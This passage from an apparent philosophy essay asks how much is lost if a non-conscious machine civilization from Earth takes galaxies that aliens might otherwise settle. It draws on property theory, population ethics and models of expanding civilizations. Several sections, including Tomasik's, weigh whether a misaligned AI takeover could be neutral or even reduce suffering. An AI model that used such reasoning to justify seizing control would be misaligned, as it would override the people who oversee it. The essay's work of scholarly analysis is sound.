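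The choice of neutral level greatly changes the result in the table's example. The machines take 60 points from existing people and prevent 80 lives at 8 points each. If the neutral level is zero, the total loss is 700. At 6, each missing life adds only 2 points to the loss, and the total is 220. At 9, each missing life counts as a gain of 1 point, and the result is a net gain of 20. Giving up neutrality therefore makes forestalled civilizations matter, but whether forestalling them is bad depends on how good their lives would have been compared with the neutral level, and philosophers disagree about where that level is.

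Broome considers whether we could avoid the problem by giving less weight to well-being the later it comes. Over cosmic time, this would remove almost all the weight of future well-being. At a discount rate of one part in a million per year, a life a billion years from now would count for less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ of a life today. But Broome finds it unbelievable that well-being matters less because it comes later. On a constant discount rate, killing thousands in Caesar's Gallic Wars would have been far worse than killing millions in the Second World War.

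He allows that neutrality may still have one role. A couple may do nothing wrong by not having a child, even if having one would make the world better. Perhaps we are likewise not morally responsible for population, and may ignore how our actions change it. The builders of an AI might then owe nothing to civilizations that would otherwise have arisen, even though the universe would be worse without them. The dispute would then be about what first arrivals owe to others rather than the value of the outcome.

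### Locke's proviso

John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) gave the classic account of how people can come to own things that nobody owns. Locke held that God gave the earth to mankind in common, but that each person owns his own body and labour. By working on something, a person mixes his labour with it and makes it his, at least where there is "enough, and as good left in common for others", a condition philosophers call Locke's proviso. Locke compares taking land to drinking from a river, where a man who takes a long drink injures nobody if the whole river is left for the next.

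A civilization that takes the first few of twenty billion galaxies leaves plenty for others, much like Locke's man drinking from a river, but one that takes everything within reach leaves nothing for anyone else there. Locke also says that people may take only as much as they can use "to any advantage of life" before it spoils, and that the rest belongs to others. He was writing about humans, so applying this to machines is an analogy, but machines that experience nothing get no advantage of life from a galaxy in the ordinary sense. Everything they held might then count as waste that others could take.

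Locke's emphasis on labour favours the machines, though. His example of vacant land was inland America, even though he describes its inhabitants in the same chapter. He doubted that a thousand uncultivated acres there supported life as well as ten cultivated acres in Devon. An efficient machine civilization could make the same argument for taking planets from aliens who made little use of them.

Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, saw a danger that Locke's proviso would forbid all permanent property. Suppose Z is the first person for whom nothing is left. Y, the last person to take something, made Z worse off and so had no right to take it. But then the person before Y left Y with nothing he could rightfully take, so that person had no right either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first person who took anything. The argument, applied to a finite region of space,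 would rule out even the first claim to a galaxy, however many remained.

Nozick avoids the problem by distinguishing between losing the chance to acquire something and losing the use of something that one could previously use freely. He adopts a weaker proviso that forbids only the second loss, unless the person who takes the thing compensates those who lose its use. This gives different results for the three groups. A civilization has a clear claim if the machines take its own planets. One that has never left its home planet is harder to classify, because it loses the use of galaxies that it could not yet reach.

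Nozick takes a case from Hastings Rashdall in which a traveller reaches the only water in a desert a few miles ahead of others and claims all of it. Nozick thinks his proviso deals correctly with cases like this, where one person takes the whole supply of something necessary for life, so it protects people who arrive late. But those travellers exist and are already on their way, and they will die without the water. Aliens who lost only extra galaxies would have a weaker case, unless they needed those galaxies to survive.

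Nozick's remarks on discoveries are more useful for latecomers who do not yet exist. Someone who finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes the whole supply does not make others worse off if nobody else would have found it. As time passes, it becomes more likely that somebody would have, and this might limit the finder's rights. For the same reason, Nozick suggests that patents last roughly as long as others would have needed to make the invention independently. By that reasoning, machines could hold a galaxy until about when others would have reached it. Their right to it, like the displaced share, would depend on whether anyone else would have come.

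A time limit of this kind could protect people born long after the galaxy was taken. It would not protect a civilization that the machines prevent from arising, because no member of it ever exists to fall below what Nozick calls the baseline, the position people would have had if the galaxy had not been taken. Perversely, machines could avoid any obligation they might have had to intelligent life on a planet by dismantling the planet before that life appears.

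Nozick does not say exactly what the baseline is, which is a problem even for existing civilizations. He argues that private property on Earth can leave people who own no land better off than if nobody owned any, because property makes the economy more productive and creates jobs. Locke similarly claimed that a farmer who encloses ten acres and lives as well from them as he could from a hundred uncultivated ones gives ninety acres to mankind. Machines might compensate their neighbours in this way by trading with them, but not if they kept everyone out and shared nothing.

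Critics dispute Nozick's account from both sides. *John Locke*, an essay on problems in Locke's theory of property, argues that someone who is merely too late to claim a particular plot is not worse off in the sense Locke intended. This view gives latecomers weaker grounds for complaint than Nozick's does, though a civilization that found every galaxy taken could still complain that nothing as good was left. G. A. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, argues that even if people own themselves, it does not follow that some may hold vastly more of the world's resources than others. If he is right, arriving first would not by itself entitle anyone to billions of galaxies.

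On the total view, these rights matter only through their effects on well-being. If machines took an unclaimed galaxy where happy people would otherwise have lived, the outcome on this view would be worse, even if the machines fully complied with Locke's and Nozick's rules for acquiring property.

### The cosmic host

Locke and Nozick wrote about people sharing one planet. In his draft manuscript *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom considers what we might owe to civilizations elsewhere. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host": one or more powerful beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They could be galactic civilizations, superintelligent machines, the makers of a simulation we live in, or gods. Such beings may also have converged or agreed on rules, called cosmic norms. Bostrom argues that we would have both moral and prudential reasons to respect these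 norms.

Bostrom therefore thinks that any superintelligence we build should be a good cosmic citizen, cooperative and respectful of the host's interests. The norms might let it use "a certain portion" of the resources it controls for its own purposes. He also mentions "resource-satiable" goals, which a limited amount of resources can mostly satisfy. Human values seem to be like this, since most of us would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. Giving an AI such a goal might be easier than aligning it fully with human wishes. It would probably also leave more room for others, although Bostrom is interested in it mainly as a way to make the AI more acceptable to the host.

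Bostrom proposes no rule for unclaimed matter or for civilizations that arrive late. He lists several ways the cosmic order might weight different parties, including one vote per civilization, one vote per joule of free energy, and extra votes for civilizations that came earlier. He argues that we should not insist on whichever seems fairest to us if the cosmic order is different. The choice would matter greatly to latecomers, because votes by energy or seniority would favour machines that had already taken most of the galaxies.

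The host also consists, by definition, of the powerful. A young civilization confined to one planet would have no say unless stronger members chose to protect it, and one that never arose would have no say at all. *What can we say about the cosmic host?*, a later response, argues that the idea needs better grounding for its assumptions about what advanced AIs would want, whether aliens would be rational and inclined to expand, and whether such different minds would come to think alike.

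## The case that displacing other civilizations could be neutral or good

The loss from displacing other civilizations depends on what they would have done with the galaxies, regardless of what machines might owe them. The loss formula represents this as v, which is zero if those civilizations would also have been machines without experience, and negative if they would have contained more suffering than happiness.

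### Aliens without experience

The philosopher Susan Schneider argued in *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (Nautilus, 2020; first published 2016) that the most advanced aliens may feel nothing. Earth is a young planet, so the oldest civilizations could be billions of years ahead of ours. Judging by humans, a species may need only a few hundred years to go from biological to artificial intelligence, so most old civilizations would have made that change long ago. Machines would also be better at expanding. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most about 200 times. Machines can keep backups and survive interstellar journeys that would be hard on biological life.

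Machines could still be conscious, but Schneider doubts it. Silicon may be the wrong material, since carbon seems chemically better suited to complex life and might be better suited to experience too. Even if silicon can support consciousness, the features that make a machine intelligent may not make it conscious, so engineers might have to build in consciousness deliberately. They have reasons not to, because a company whose care robots turned out to be sentient could face accusations of slavery and a ban on its products. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, Schneider also thinks a self-improving machine might drop consciousness for efficiency. People need conscious attention mostly for unfamiliar tasks. An experienced driver can manage a familiar road largely without it, so a machine that had mastered everything might never need it.

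The efficiency argument assumes that the machine has nothing left to learn, but an expanding civilization keeps reaching new places and may meet rivals as capable as itself. The argument about engineers is incomplete because engineers can reliably avoid building conscious machines only if they know what produces consciousness. They might also want some machines to be conscious, especially if they hoped to move their own minds into them.

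Schneider suggests a partial test of the argument about silicon. Doctors may one day replace parts of the brain involved in attention and working memory with chips. If patients lost some kind of experience, and only chips made from biological neurons avoided this, silicon would look like the wrong material for consciousness. But the test could miss such a loss, because a patient whose chip copied the brain region's function perfectly would report the same experiences whether or not they still had them.

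Schneider has not always leaned this way. In the chapter *Alien Minds* (listed as 2009), she thought superintelligent aliens would probably be conscious. In another chapter with the same title (2015), she treated the question as open. The first chapter's abstract must be later than its listed date, because it discusses Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober argue that we should assume aliens are conscious if their behaviour is sophisticated enough. Schwitzgebel explains in a Nautilus interview, *Aliens Probably Have Consciousness*, that this means complex communication, cooperation and planning. He says that a middling estimate among astrobiologists is one technological civilization per galaxy over the galaxy's lifetime, or about a trillion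 in the observable universe. Their argument requires only a thousand. If we were conscious and the others were not, we would be extraordinarily lucky, and under the Copernican principle, we should not assume that our place in the universe is special.

Schwitzgebel and Pober make an exception for "consciousness mimics", systems designed to imitate the outward signs of consciousness, and they include today's language models in this group. An alien AI that learned to talk by copying its makers would also be a mimic, while one that developed in some other way might not be. Schwitzgebel says he and Pober are both somewhat sceptical that future AI could be conscious, Pober more so.

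The Copernican argument is also about species, whereas the loss depends on who ends up with the galaxies. Conscious species might be common, and most of them might build non-conscious machines that do the expanding. In such a universe, we would not be unusually lucky to be conscious, yet most of the territory would go to those machines. The working paper *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* requires only that some species made of very different materials are conscious. This would weaken the case that only carbon can support experience, but we still would not know what share of expanding civilizations are conscious.

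### How much the loss shrinks

Let r be the share of expanding civilizations that are non-conscious. If they take as much territory as conscious ones, the expected loss is multiplied by 1 − r. In the hundred-galaxy example, the open universe scored 57.6, assuming other civilizations would use the galaxies as well as humans would. That score falls to 28.8 if r is 0.5 and to 5.76 if r is 0.9. The machines still rank below the open universe, but the difference is much smaller.

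Non-conscious civilizations may hold a larger share of territory than their share of the number of civilizations. Suppose half of expanding civilizations are non-conscious, but each takes three times as much territory as a conscious one because it expands sooner or faster. Non-conscious civilizations would then hold three quarters of the territory, so displacing other civilizations would deny conscious life a quarter of the territory taken, rather than half.

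This discount overlaps with the one Riché makes for aliens who lose control of their AI. Many of the civilizations that count as misaligned in his model would also be non-conscious, so applying both discounts in full would count them twice. But the two groups are not identical, because a misaligned AI could be conscious, and aliens could deliberately hand their future to non-conscious machines.

A non-conscious takeover of Earth would be evidence that r is high. Suppose we think it equally likely that 10 per cent or 90 per cent of expanding civilizations are non-conscious, so our average estimate of r is 0.5. If Earth is typical, a non-conscious civilization is nine times as likely to emerge here in the second case as in the first. Its emergence would therefore raise the probability of the second case from 50 to 90 per cent, and our average estimate of r from 0.5 to 0.82. The expected loss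 in the example would then be 10.4 instead of 28.8.

The general rule is:

**New average of r = old average + (variance of r ÷ old average)**

The less certain we are about r beforehand, the more the takeover should change our estimate of it. Someone who thought every value from 0 to 1 equally likely would raise their estimate from 1/2 to 2/3, while someone who already knew r would not change theirs.

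People deciding today whether to prevent a takeover should use the higher estimate, even though no takeover has happened, because a takeover causes a loss only if it occurs, and it is more likely to occur in a universe where takeovers are common. The adjustment should be smaller if we know that Earth is unusual. For example, if humans lost control of AI because of a commercial or military race that most species avoid, we would learn little about other species from it.

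### Aliens whose lives go badly

Conscious aliens might still have a negative v. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, thinks it moderately likely that intelligent civilizations tend to be conscious, since animals on Earth seem to have converged on consciousness and it appears useful for planning. But he expects civilizations that settle space to run huge numbers of computations, some of which would suffer. Aliens might simulate animals for science or amusement, or use "suffering subroutines", program components that resemble the pain processes in our brains. Because life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, a civilization that captured far more could create much more suffering than nature does, even if only a small share of its computations suffered.

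Tomasik asks whether human colonization would be more humane than alien colonization. Humans seem more compassionate than most animals on Earth, perhaps because of parental care and trade, although any technological species might share some of these influences. We would also expect to prefer our own society's morals to those of a random alien society. But computations inspired by human minds might contain more of what we recognize as suffering than alien computations would, because alien minds would be less like ours.

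Tomasik supposes that humans are more humane than random aliens, so that colonization guided by human values would cause 0.5 units of suffering and alien colonization 1 unit, leaving happiness out of the calculation. Human colonization would then cause less expected suffering than our absence only if aliens were more than 50 per cent likely to come in our place. But humans might lose control to a rogue AI or to evolutionary pressures. If this happened half the time and the result was as bad as alien colonization, the expected suffering from Earth would rise to 0.75 units, and the aliens would have to be more than 75 per cent likely to come. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that they would.

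He also varies the harm done by a rogue AI and assumes that aliens are as likely to create one as we are. If rogue AIs cause no suffering and half of all civilizations lose control to one, colonization by aliens would cause an average of 0.5 units of suffering. If there is a 75 per cent chance that aliens would otherwise come, a takeover by a non-conscious AI from Earth would prevent 0.375 units of expected suffering. On these assumptions, the takeover reduces expected suffering whenever there is any chance of aliens coming.

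Tomasik is reluctant to draw that conclusion about an AI that people might actually build. He considers a "paperclipper", an AI that pursues a pointless goal and wipes out alien wildlife as it spreads. Wiping out wildlife might reduce suffering, but an AI intelligent enough to take over would probably do science, perhaps experiment on sentient creatures, and need many robots that might be sentient too. The benefit therefore depends on the machines not being sentient and not creating anything that is.

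Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider happiness as well as suffering in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. They expect aliens to share fewer of the values that humans would hold after careful reflection, because those values may depend on human culture and the human brain. Several readers of their draft disagreed, saying they expected their own considered values not to depend on being human.

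The pair imagine two people, Ana and Chris. Ana thinks human colonization would do more harm than good, so she should expect the same of alien colonization. Chris thinks human colonization would do more good than harm, but this does not tell him whether alien colonization would be good. It might be less good than ours, or harmful.

In their formula, a human civilization creates an amount of good V and an amount of harm D. An alien civilization's ratio of good to harm is q times the human ratio, with q between 0 and 1. The total amount of good and harm it creates is a times the human total, with a also between 0 and 1, because many alien goals might be neither good nor bad by our standards. (Brauner and Grosse-Holz write r for the quantity called q here.) The net value of the alien civilization is:

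**a × (V + D) × (qV/D − 1) ÷ (qV/D + 1)**

This is positive only if q × V/D is greater than 1. For example, suppose that humans create 3 units of good and 1 of harm, a net value of 2, and that a is 0.5:

| q | Alien good | Alien harm | Net value | v, compared with humans | Open universe in the hundred-galaxy example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.33 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
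| 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −14.4 |

In the last row, the machines score higher than the open universe because they displace a civilization that would have done more harm than good. Changing *a* cannot turn a gain into a loss or the reverse, but a very small *a* brings *v* close to zero. If alien goals were mostly unrelated to what we value, displacing aliens would be almost neutral.

### Reasons to expect worthwhile aliens

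Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that future agents are more likely to create good than harm on purpose. Most suffering is a side effect. People who eat factory-farmed meat want cheap food, not suffering animals, and even an AI that only wants to make paperclips doesn't dislike flourishing life. Agents who care about happiness, by contrast, would use their resources to create it efficiently. The best futures should therefore contain more net good than the bad ones contain net harm. Their argument is about humans and their successors, but aliens who cared about happiness would also create it on purpose. The argument is much weaker if hardly any aliens care about happiness, because most of what matters would then be side effects.

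Evolution gives some reason to think that aliens might care about others, since Evira's argument about fun and learning may also apply to morality. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who thinks aliens might care about reducing suffering as much as humans do if impartial concern for others grows out of cooperative instincts and rational reflection. This is less likely if such concern depends on particular human cultures, although similar economic conditions might produce similar cultures elsewhere. Humans are mixed evidence, since they have extended moral concern to strangers and, in part, to animals, but have also committed genocide and built factory farms.

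The researcher Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that a species able to settle space might be more moral or peaceful than we are, because it would first have to cooperate instead of fighting endlessly. Tomasik replied that authoritarian rule or strong loyalty within a group could also stop the fighting, without any compassion for outsiders. He thinks much depends on which species settles space. Had bonobos taken our place on Earth, they might have been more compassionate than humans, while chimpanzees might have been much less so.

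In 2022, Nate Soares roughly estimated the odds that many rather than few advanced alien species are conscious at between 1:2 and 1:3. He thought human consciousness may be an accident of our evolutionary history, but put the chance of a huge mistake in his reasoning at about one in four. He also guessed that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI.

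Even so, Soares guessed that a future shaped by a randomly chosen alien species would be much better than an empty universe. He expected conscious aliens to produce both the best and the worst outcomes, but thought conscious, sadistic species would be fairly rare. He also thought humans might, on reflection, value some aliens that had no experiences, if they had a fascinating history and culture and were good company.

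If only experience counts, as the comparison with an empty universe assumes, this last source of value disappears and non-conscious aliens have no value, however interesting they are. Soares's odds imply a one-quarter to one-third chance that many advanced species are conscious, before allowing for mistakes in his reasoning. Most of the expected value of an open universe would come from that possibility. If culture without experience has value, machines from Earth might have some too, though Soares expected a misaligned AI to create something much simpler and duller than an evolved species would.

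Riché is more optimistic about aliens relative to humans, guessing 95 to 99 per cent. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* suggests that only a narrow range of species may be able to produce a civilization that settles space, so those that do may be alike. Riché's main reason, though, is our ignorance of the far future.

But two quantities can differ greatly even when we are deeply uncertain about both. Suppose two sealed boxes are each independently equally likely to contain nothing or 100 coins. Each contains 50 coins on average, but half the time one has 100 more than the other. Ignorance can justify assigning both the same expected value, but only if we have the same information about each.

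Riché gives an 80 per cent confidence range of 0.25 to 2 for the ratio of alien to human value. A lognormal distribution fitted to this range, which is a bell curve for the logarithm of the ratio, has a mean of about 0.98 but a median of only about 0.71. On this distribution, aliens have about a two in three chance of doing worse than humans, but a smaller chance of doing much better raises the average. A figure of 95 to 99 per cent is therefore consistent with the range only as an average. The lognormal distribution also excludes negative values, so it cannot represent the harmful civilizations that concern Tomasik.

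The average of v is enough for the loss formula if v is independent of the other factors. But we do not have the same information about humans and aliens. We judge outcomes by our own values, which other humans and their descendants are more likely to share than aliens are. Suppose that, with probability w, a civilization's origins make no difference to its eventual value, and that otherwise aliens produce half as much value as humans. The expected ratio of alien to human value is then w + (1 − w)/2. This is 75 per cent if w is 0.5, but reaches 95 per cent only if w is 0.9, and 99 per cent only if w is 0.98.

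To accept Riché's figure, we would therefore have to be very confident that origins do not matter much, or that aliens would do nearly as well even if origins did matter. We cannot base that confidence on ignorance, so we would need evidence that spacefaring species are alike. We have some reason to expect them to share abilities, since any species that sends probes to other galaxies must be able to plan and cooperate. But such a species could still mistreat the minds in its computers.

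### Sparing resources for civilizations with other values

A reply to *Alien colonization of Earth's impact …* raises the idea of evidential cooperation in large worlds, which gives us a reason to leave resources for aliens even if we do not value what they would do with them. The idea assumes a universe with many civilizations that face a decision like ours and reason about it in similar ways, even though they want different things.

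If identical twins face the same choice in separate rooms, each twin's choice is evidence about the other's. Similarly, if we decide to prevent an AI that would take everything from its neighbours, our decision is evidence that other civilizations will prevent such AIs too, and some of them will have neighbours who share our values.

Suppose that preventing such an AI takes effort that would have produced 1 unit of value by our standards if used elsewhere. A thousand distant civilizations face the same choice, and each would produce 10 units of value by our standards if it made the effort. The expected benefit exceeds the loss if our decision raises the probability that each of them makes the effort by more than 1 in 10,000. If the aliens near us would use the resources we left them to do 100 units of harm by our standards, the required increase in probability is about 1 in 100.

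It is hard to know whether the real correlation is large enough. Tomasik considered a related possibility, that if humans failed or refused to colonize space, other civilizations might be slightly less likely to colonize it too. He thought this effect was probably weak because he assumed that decisions on different planets have little logical connection. A very large number of civilizations could make up for a weak correlation, but not if there were no correlation at all. People who accept causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, would not count the distant benefits.

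This argument works even if the aliens are not conscious. A non-conscious civilization could still have goals and reason about what others will do, so its decisions could be correlated with ours. We might therefore have a reason to leave resources to non-conscious neighbours, provided that civilizations elsewhere share our concern for experience and could benefit from similar restraint. The neighbours' galaxies would still score zero, just as they would if machines from Earth had taken them.

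## How common expanding civilizations are

What aliens would do with a galaxy matters to the comparison only if some of them would have reached it. Nobody has detected an alien civilization, so researchers rely on indirect evidence: when humans appeared, how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, and how empty the sky looks.

### Olson's expanding spheres

The simplest model is mostly geometry. Olson (2015), in *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations*, assumes that a few civilizations send out probes that copy themselves. The probes spend perhaps a few thousand years at each galaxy and millions of years travelling to the next, so over billions of years the frontier moves outwards at a nearly constant speed. Each civilization starts at a random place and fills a growing sphere. The share of space that nobody has reached is then:

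**g(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′)**

- g(t) is the unoccupied share of space at time t after the Big Bang.
- f(t′) is the rate at which expanding civilizations appear at an earlier time t′, per unit of volume and per unit of time.
- V(t′, t) is the volume that a civilization starting at t′ fills by time t. Its radius is the comoving distance that a frontier moving at speed v covers in that time.

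The formula comes from counting the civilizations expected to reach a given point in space. A civilization that started at t′ has reached the point by time t only if it started inside a sphere of volume V(t′, t) around the point. Multiplying f by V for every earlier moment and adding up the results gives the expected number that would have reached the point. If civilizations start independently, the chance that none has reached it is e raised to minus that number. Physicists use the same formula for bubbles that grow and merge when a material changes phase.

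Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, give a short formula for the share of space that is unoccupied today, g = exp(−αv³s), where α is the peak rate at which expanding civilizations appear, v is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light, and s is about 1,268, a number that sums up the history of planet formation and cosmic expansion. If α is 0.001 per billion years in a cube a billion light years on each side, the whole affectable universe gains about 19 expanding civilizations every billion years. If they travel at half the speed of light, v³ is 0.125, and the expected number that would have reached any given point is 0.001 × 0.125 × 1,268, or 0.16. The unoccupied share is then e^−0.16, or 85 per cent, so civilizations would already hold 15 per cent of space.

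| Peak rate α | Speed v | Space occupied today | Chance that we see none of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.5 | 2% | 90% |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 15% | 33% |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 60% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 80% | Less than 0.01% |

The last column comes from another formula of Olson and Ord's, which gives the expected number of visible civilizations as α(1 − v³)s. Light from an expanding civilization arrives before its probes do, so we could see the civilization for a while before the probes reached us. Faster probes would shorten that period. Civilizations expanding at nine tenths of the speed of light could therefore hold most of the universe while our sky looked empty.

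To estimate α, Olson used the date of our arrival. He assumed that expanding civilizations appear in proportion to the number of Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old that have escaped a recent gamma-ray burst, a stellar explosion that can sterilize a planet. He also assumed that humans are typical of civilizations at our stage (the self-sampling assumption). If α were high, expanding civilizations would fill space early, and few civilizations could arise as late as ours. If we arrived at the average time and others expand at half the speed of light, their territories should cover 0.7 per cent of the sky. If we arrived two standard deviations later than average, they should cover 21 per cent. The nearest territory would usually be about a billion light years away but cover around one per cent of the sky.

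### The power law for hard steps

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by the economist Robin Hanson and three co-authors, presents a simpler and more ambitious model. It replaces Olson's count of suitable planets with a rule about how evolution works. In this model, expanding or "grabby" civilizations arise only after life has passed several hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time is much longer than a planet's habitable life.

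Call the expected waiting times a₁, a₂ and so on. Since the first step is equally likely to happen at any moment, the chance that it has happened by time t is about t/a₁. If there are two steps, the first may happen at any time u, which leaves t − u for the second. Adding up over every possible u gives:

**∫₀ᵗ (1/a₁) × (t − u)/a₂ du = t²/(2a₁a₂)**

Each further step requires another integration, which raises the power of t by one. For n steps:

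**Chance of completing n hard steps by time t ≈ tⁿ ÷ (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)**

Longer expected waits lower a planet's chance of completing all the steps, but the number of steps alone determines how many times higher that chance is if the planet stays habitable twice as long. If there are three steps, each with an expected wait of 100 billion years, a planet that stays habitable for 5 billion years has about a 1 in 48,000 chance of completing them. With 10 billion years, the chance is about 1 in 6,000, which is eight (2³) times as high. With six steps, doubling the time would multiply the chance by 64 (2⁶).

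The power-law rule holds despite many complications. Easy steps and fixed delays only shorten the time available, and a step that either succeeds at once or fails for good multiplies the chance by a constant. Cancer researchers have used the same model since 1953, because a cell usually needs six or seven rare mutations to turn cancerous, and have confirmed that the risk follows a power law. The rule is less exact for a whole galaxy, where stars form and die at different times. Hanson and colleagues find that it fits at least roughly over much of the range they consider, but poorly if humans are among the first civilizations to appear.

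### Why arriving early suggests a deadline

The power law makes our arrival, when the universe was 13.8 billion years old, look surprisingly early. About 95 per cent of stars will outlast the Sun, some lasting two thousand times as long. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 100 billion years has up to a million times the chance of producing advanced life as one that stays habitable for 10 billion. Nearly all advanced life should therefore appear on long-lived planets in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 per cent of it should come after us, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, six hard steps would put us in roughly the earliest tenth of advanced life.

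One proposed explanation for why humanity appeared so early is that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe and prevent new ones from arising in their territory. All civilizations like ours would then have to appear before that happens. We would be early compared with the civilizations that would eventually arise if the universe stayed empty, but not compared with those that can arise before it fills.

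The model needs only three numbers, and a different piece of evidence fixes each.

| Parameter | Evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Birth rate | Today's date, taken as a typical starting date for an expanding civilization | Known to within about a factor of two |
| Expansion speed | We see no alien territory in the sky | More than half the speed of light |
| Hard-step power n | The timing of major events in Earth's history | 3 to 12, with 6 as a middle value |

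The estimate of the birth rate does not require that humans ever expand. Hanson and colleagues compare it to judging a planet's gravity by how high you could jump, which works even if you stay on the ground. The speed estimate relies on the warning time described above. Slow civilizations would have territories that look far larger than the full moon in our sky, while fast ones would usually arrive soon after we first saw them. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit poorly with the fact that we see no such territories.

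With these inputs, expanding civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. Roughly one arises per million galaxies, counting dwarf galaxies, and each eventually controls between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At the average density of galaxies, those territories would have radii of about 230 million to 1.5 billion light years. Our descendants could meet another civilization in 200 million to 2 billion years. In the middle case of six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, half of the simulated meeting times fall between about 0.5 and 2.2 billion years from now.

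If this is right, a machine civilization from Earth would get far less than the 500 million galaxies implied by Finnveden's simulations, whose average includes much emptier universes. It would share the universe mainly with distant neighbours. With six hard steps, we should expect at least one other civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if more than 10,000 civilizations never expand for every one that does.

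The argument for a deadline depends heavily on planets that last much longer than Earth. In Olson's model, which leaves such planets out, humans appear only slightly earlier than average even if nobody ever expands. Small stars live longest, but their planets may be poor places for life. Many keep one side permanently facing the star, are hit by strong flares or lose their atmospheres early. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems rule out advanced life only if it has to follow a path like Earth's, and that ocean worlds, which seem to be common, would avoid most of them. But nobody has found life on an ocean world, so the planets of small stars may be lifeless, and the date when humans appeared may need no special explanation. Treating that date as a random draw is also disputed, and Tristan Cook has challenged the result.

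### The chance that we are alone

Hanson and colleagues assume that expanding civilizations exist and estimate how common they are. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that there may be no other civilizations.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" criticizes the usual way of using the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the rate of star formation and the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. People tend to use a single best guess for each factor, and the paper shows with a made-up example how misleading this can be. Suppose nine factors determine the chance that a civilization arises at a star, and each could be anything from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the combined chance is one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we should then expect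 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding none is less than 10⁻⁴³. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, 21 per cent of galaxies are empty, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny. The average is still 100 civilizations, but half the time the expected number is below nine.

Nobody knows how often chemistry produces life. "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" models that rate with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, centred on an optimistic value of one origin of life per habitable planet. The model gives a mean of 27 million detectable civilizations per galaxy but a median of only 0.32, with a 52 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

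The estimate changes when it takes into account that we have seen no other civilizations. Searching a thousand stars without detecting a signal hardly affects it. If galaxy-scale engineering has a 50 per cent chance of being possible and one civilization in a hundred achieves it, then failing to find it in 100,000 galaxies raises the chance that we are alone in the observable universe to 54 per cent. The absence of any interstellar settlement in our part of the galaxy raises that chance to 85 per cent.

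The 38 per cent figure depends on how much uncertainty one allows about the origin of life. When Sandberg and colleagues instead combined other researchers' published values for each factor in different ways, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe was 10 per cent. That is still too high to ignore, but it leaves a much greater chance that there is someone for the machines to displace. The Drake equation also counts only civilizations that are detectable at one time, whereas the displaced share depends on those that arise later as well. The difference may not matter much here, since in most of the scenarios where we are alone, the reason is that life almost never begins.

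The hard-step formula is compatible with civilizations being very rare. Doubling the waiting time for each of six steps would make civilizations 64 times rarer without changing the power law. In the grabby model, the date at which we appeared determines the birth rate of expanding civilizations only if a deadline explains why we are early. If we are early by luck, or because small stars don't host life, expanding civilizations could be arbitrarily rare.

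In Olson's formula, the range between a crowded universe and an empty one is narrow. At half the speed of light, the occupied share goes from 1 to 99 per cent as α rises by a factor of about 460, which is less than three orders of magnitude. Olson and Ord consider every order of magnitude from 10¹⁰ down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ equally plausible for the rate at which human-level civilizations appear. For any fixed fraction of those civilizations that go on to expand, the prior probability of a partly filled universe is then only 2 or 3 per cent. We can rule out a full universe because we are here, so a nearly empty one is by far the most likely. The result changes greatly if we give more weight to universes with more civilizations like ours, as the self-indication assumption requires.

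### What the searches have found

Astronomers can search for expanding civilizations by their waste heat. A civilization that captures starlight, for instance with swarms of solar collectors around its stars, has to radiate the energy away afterwards. A galaxy full of such swarms would look dimmer in visible light and unusually bright in the infrared.

In 2015, Roger Griffith and colleagues searched about 100,000 sources seen by WISE, an infrared space telescope. According to Sandberg and colleagues, they found no galaxy where a civilization was using more than 85 per cent of the starlight, and only a few where one could be using more than half. Brian Lacki (2016) looked for galaxies completely hidden behind an extremely cold screen. He found none among about three million, and concluded that there are effectively no civilizations in the observable universe that use a whole galaxy's energy.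 But his search would have missed galaxies that were only partly covered or had warmer screens.

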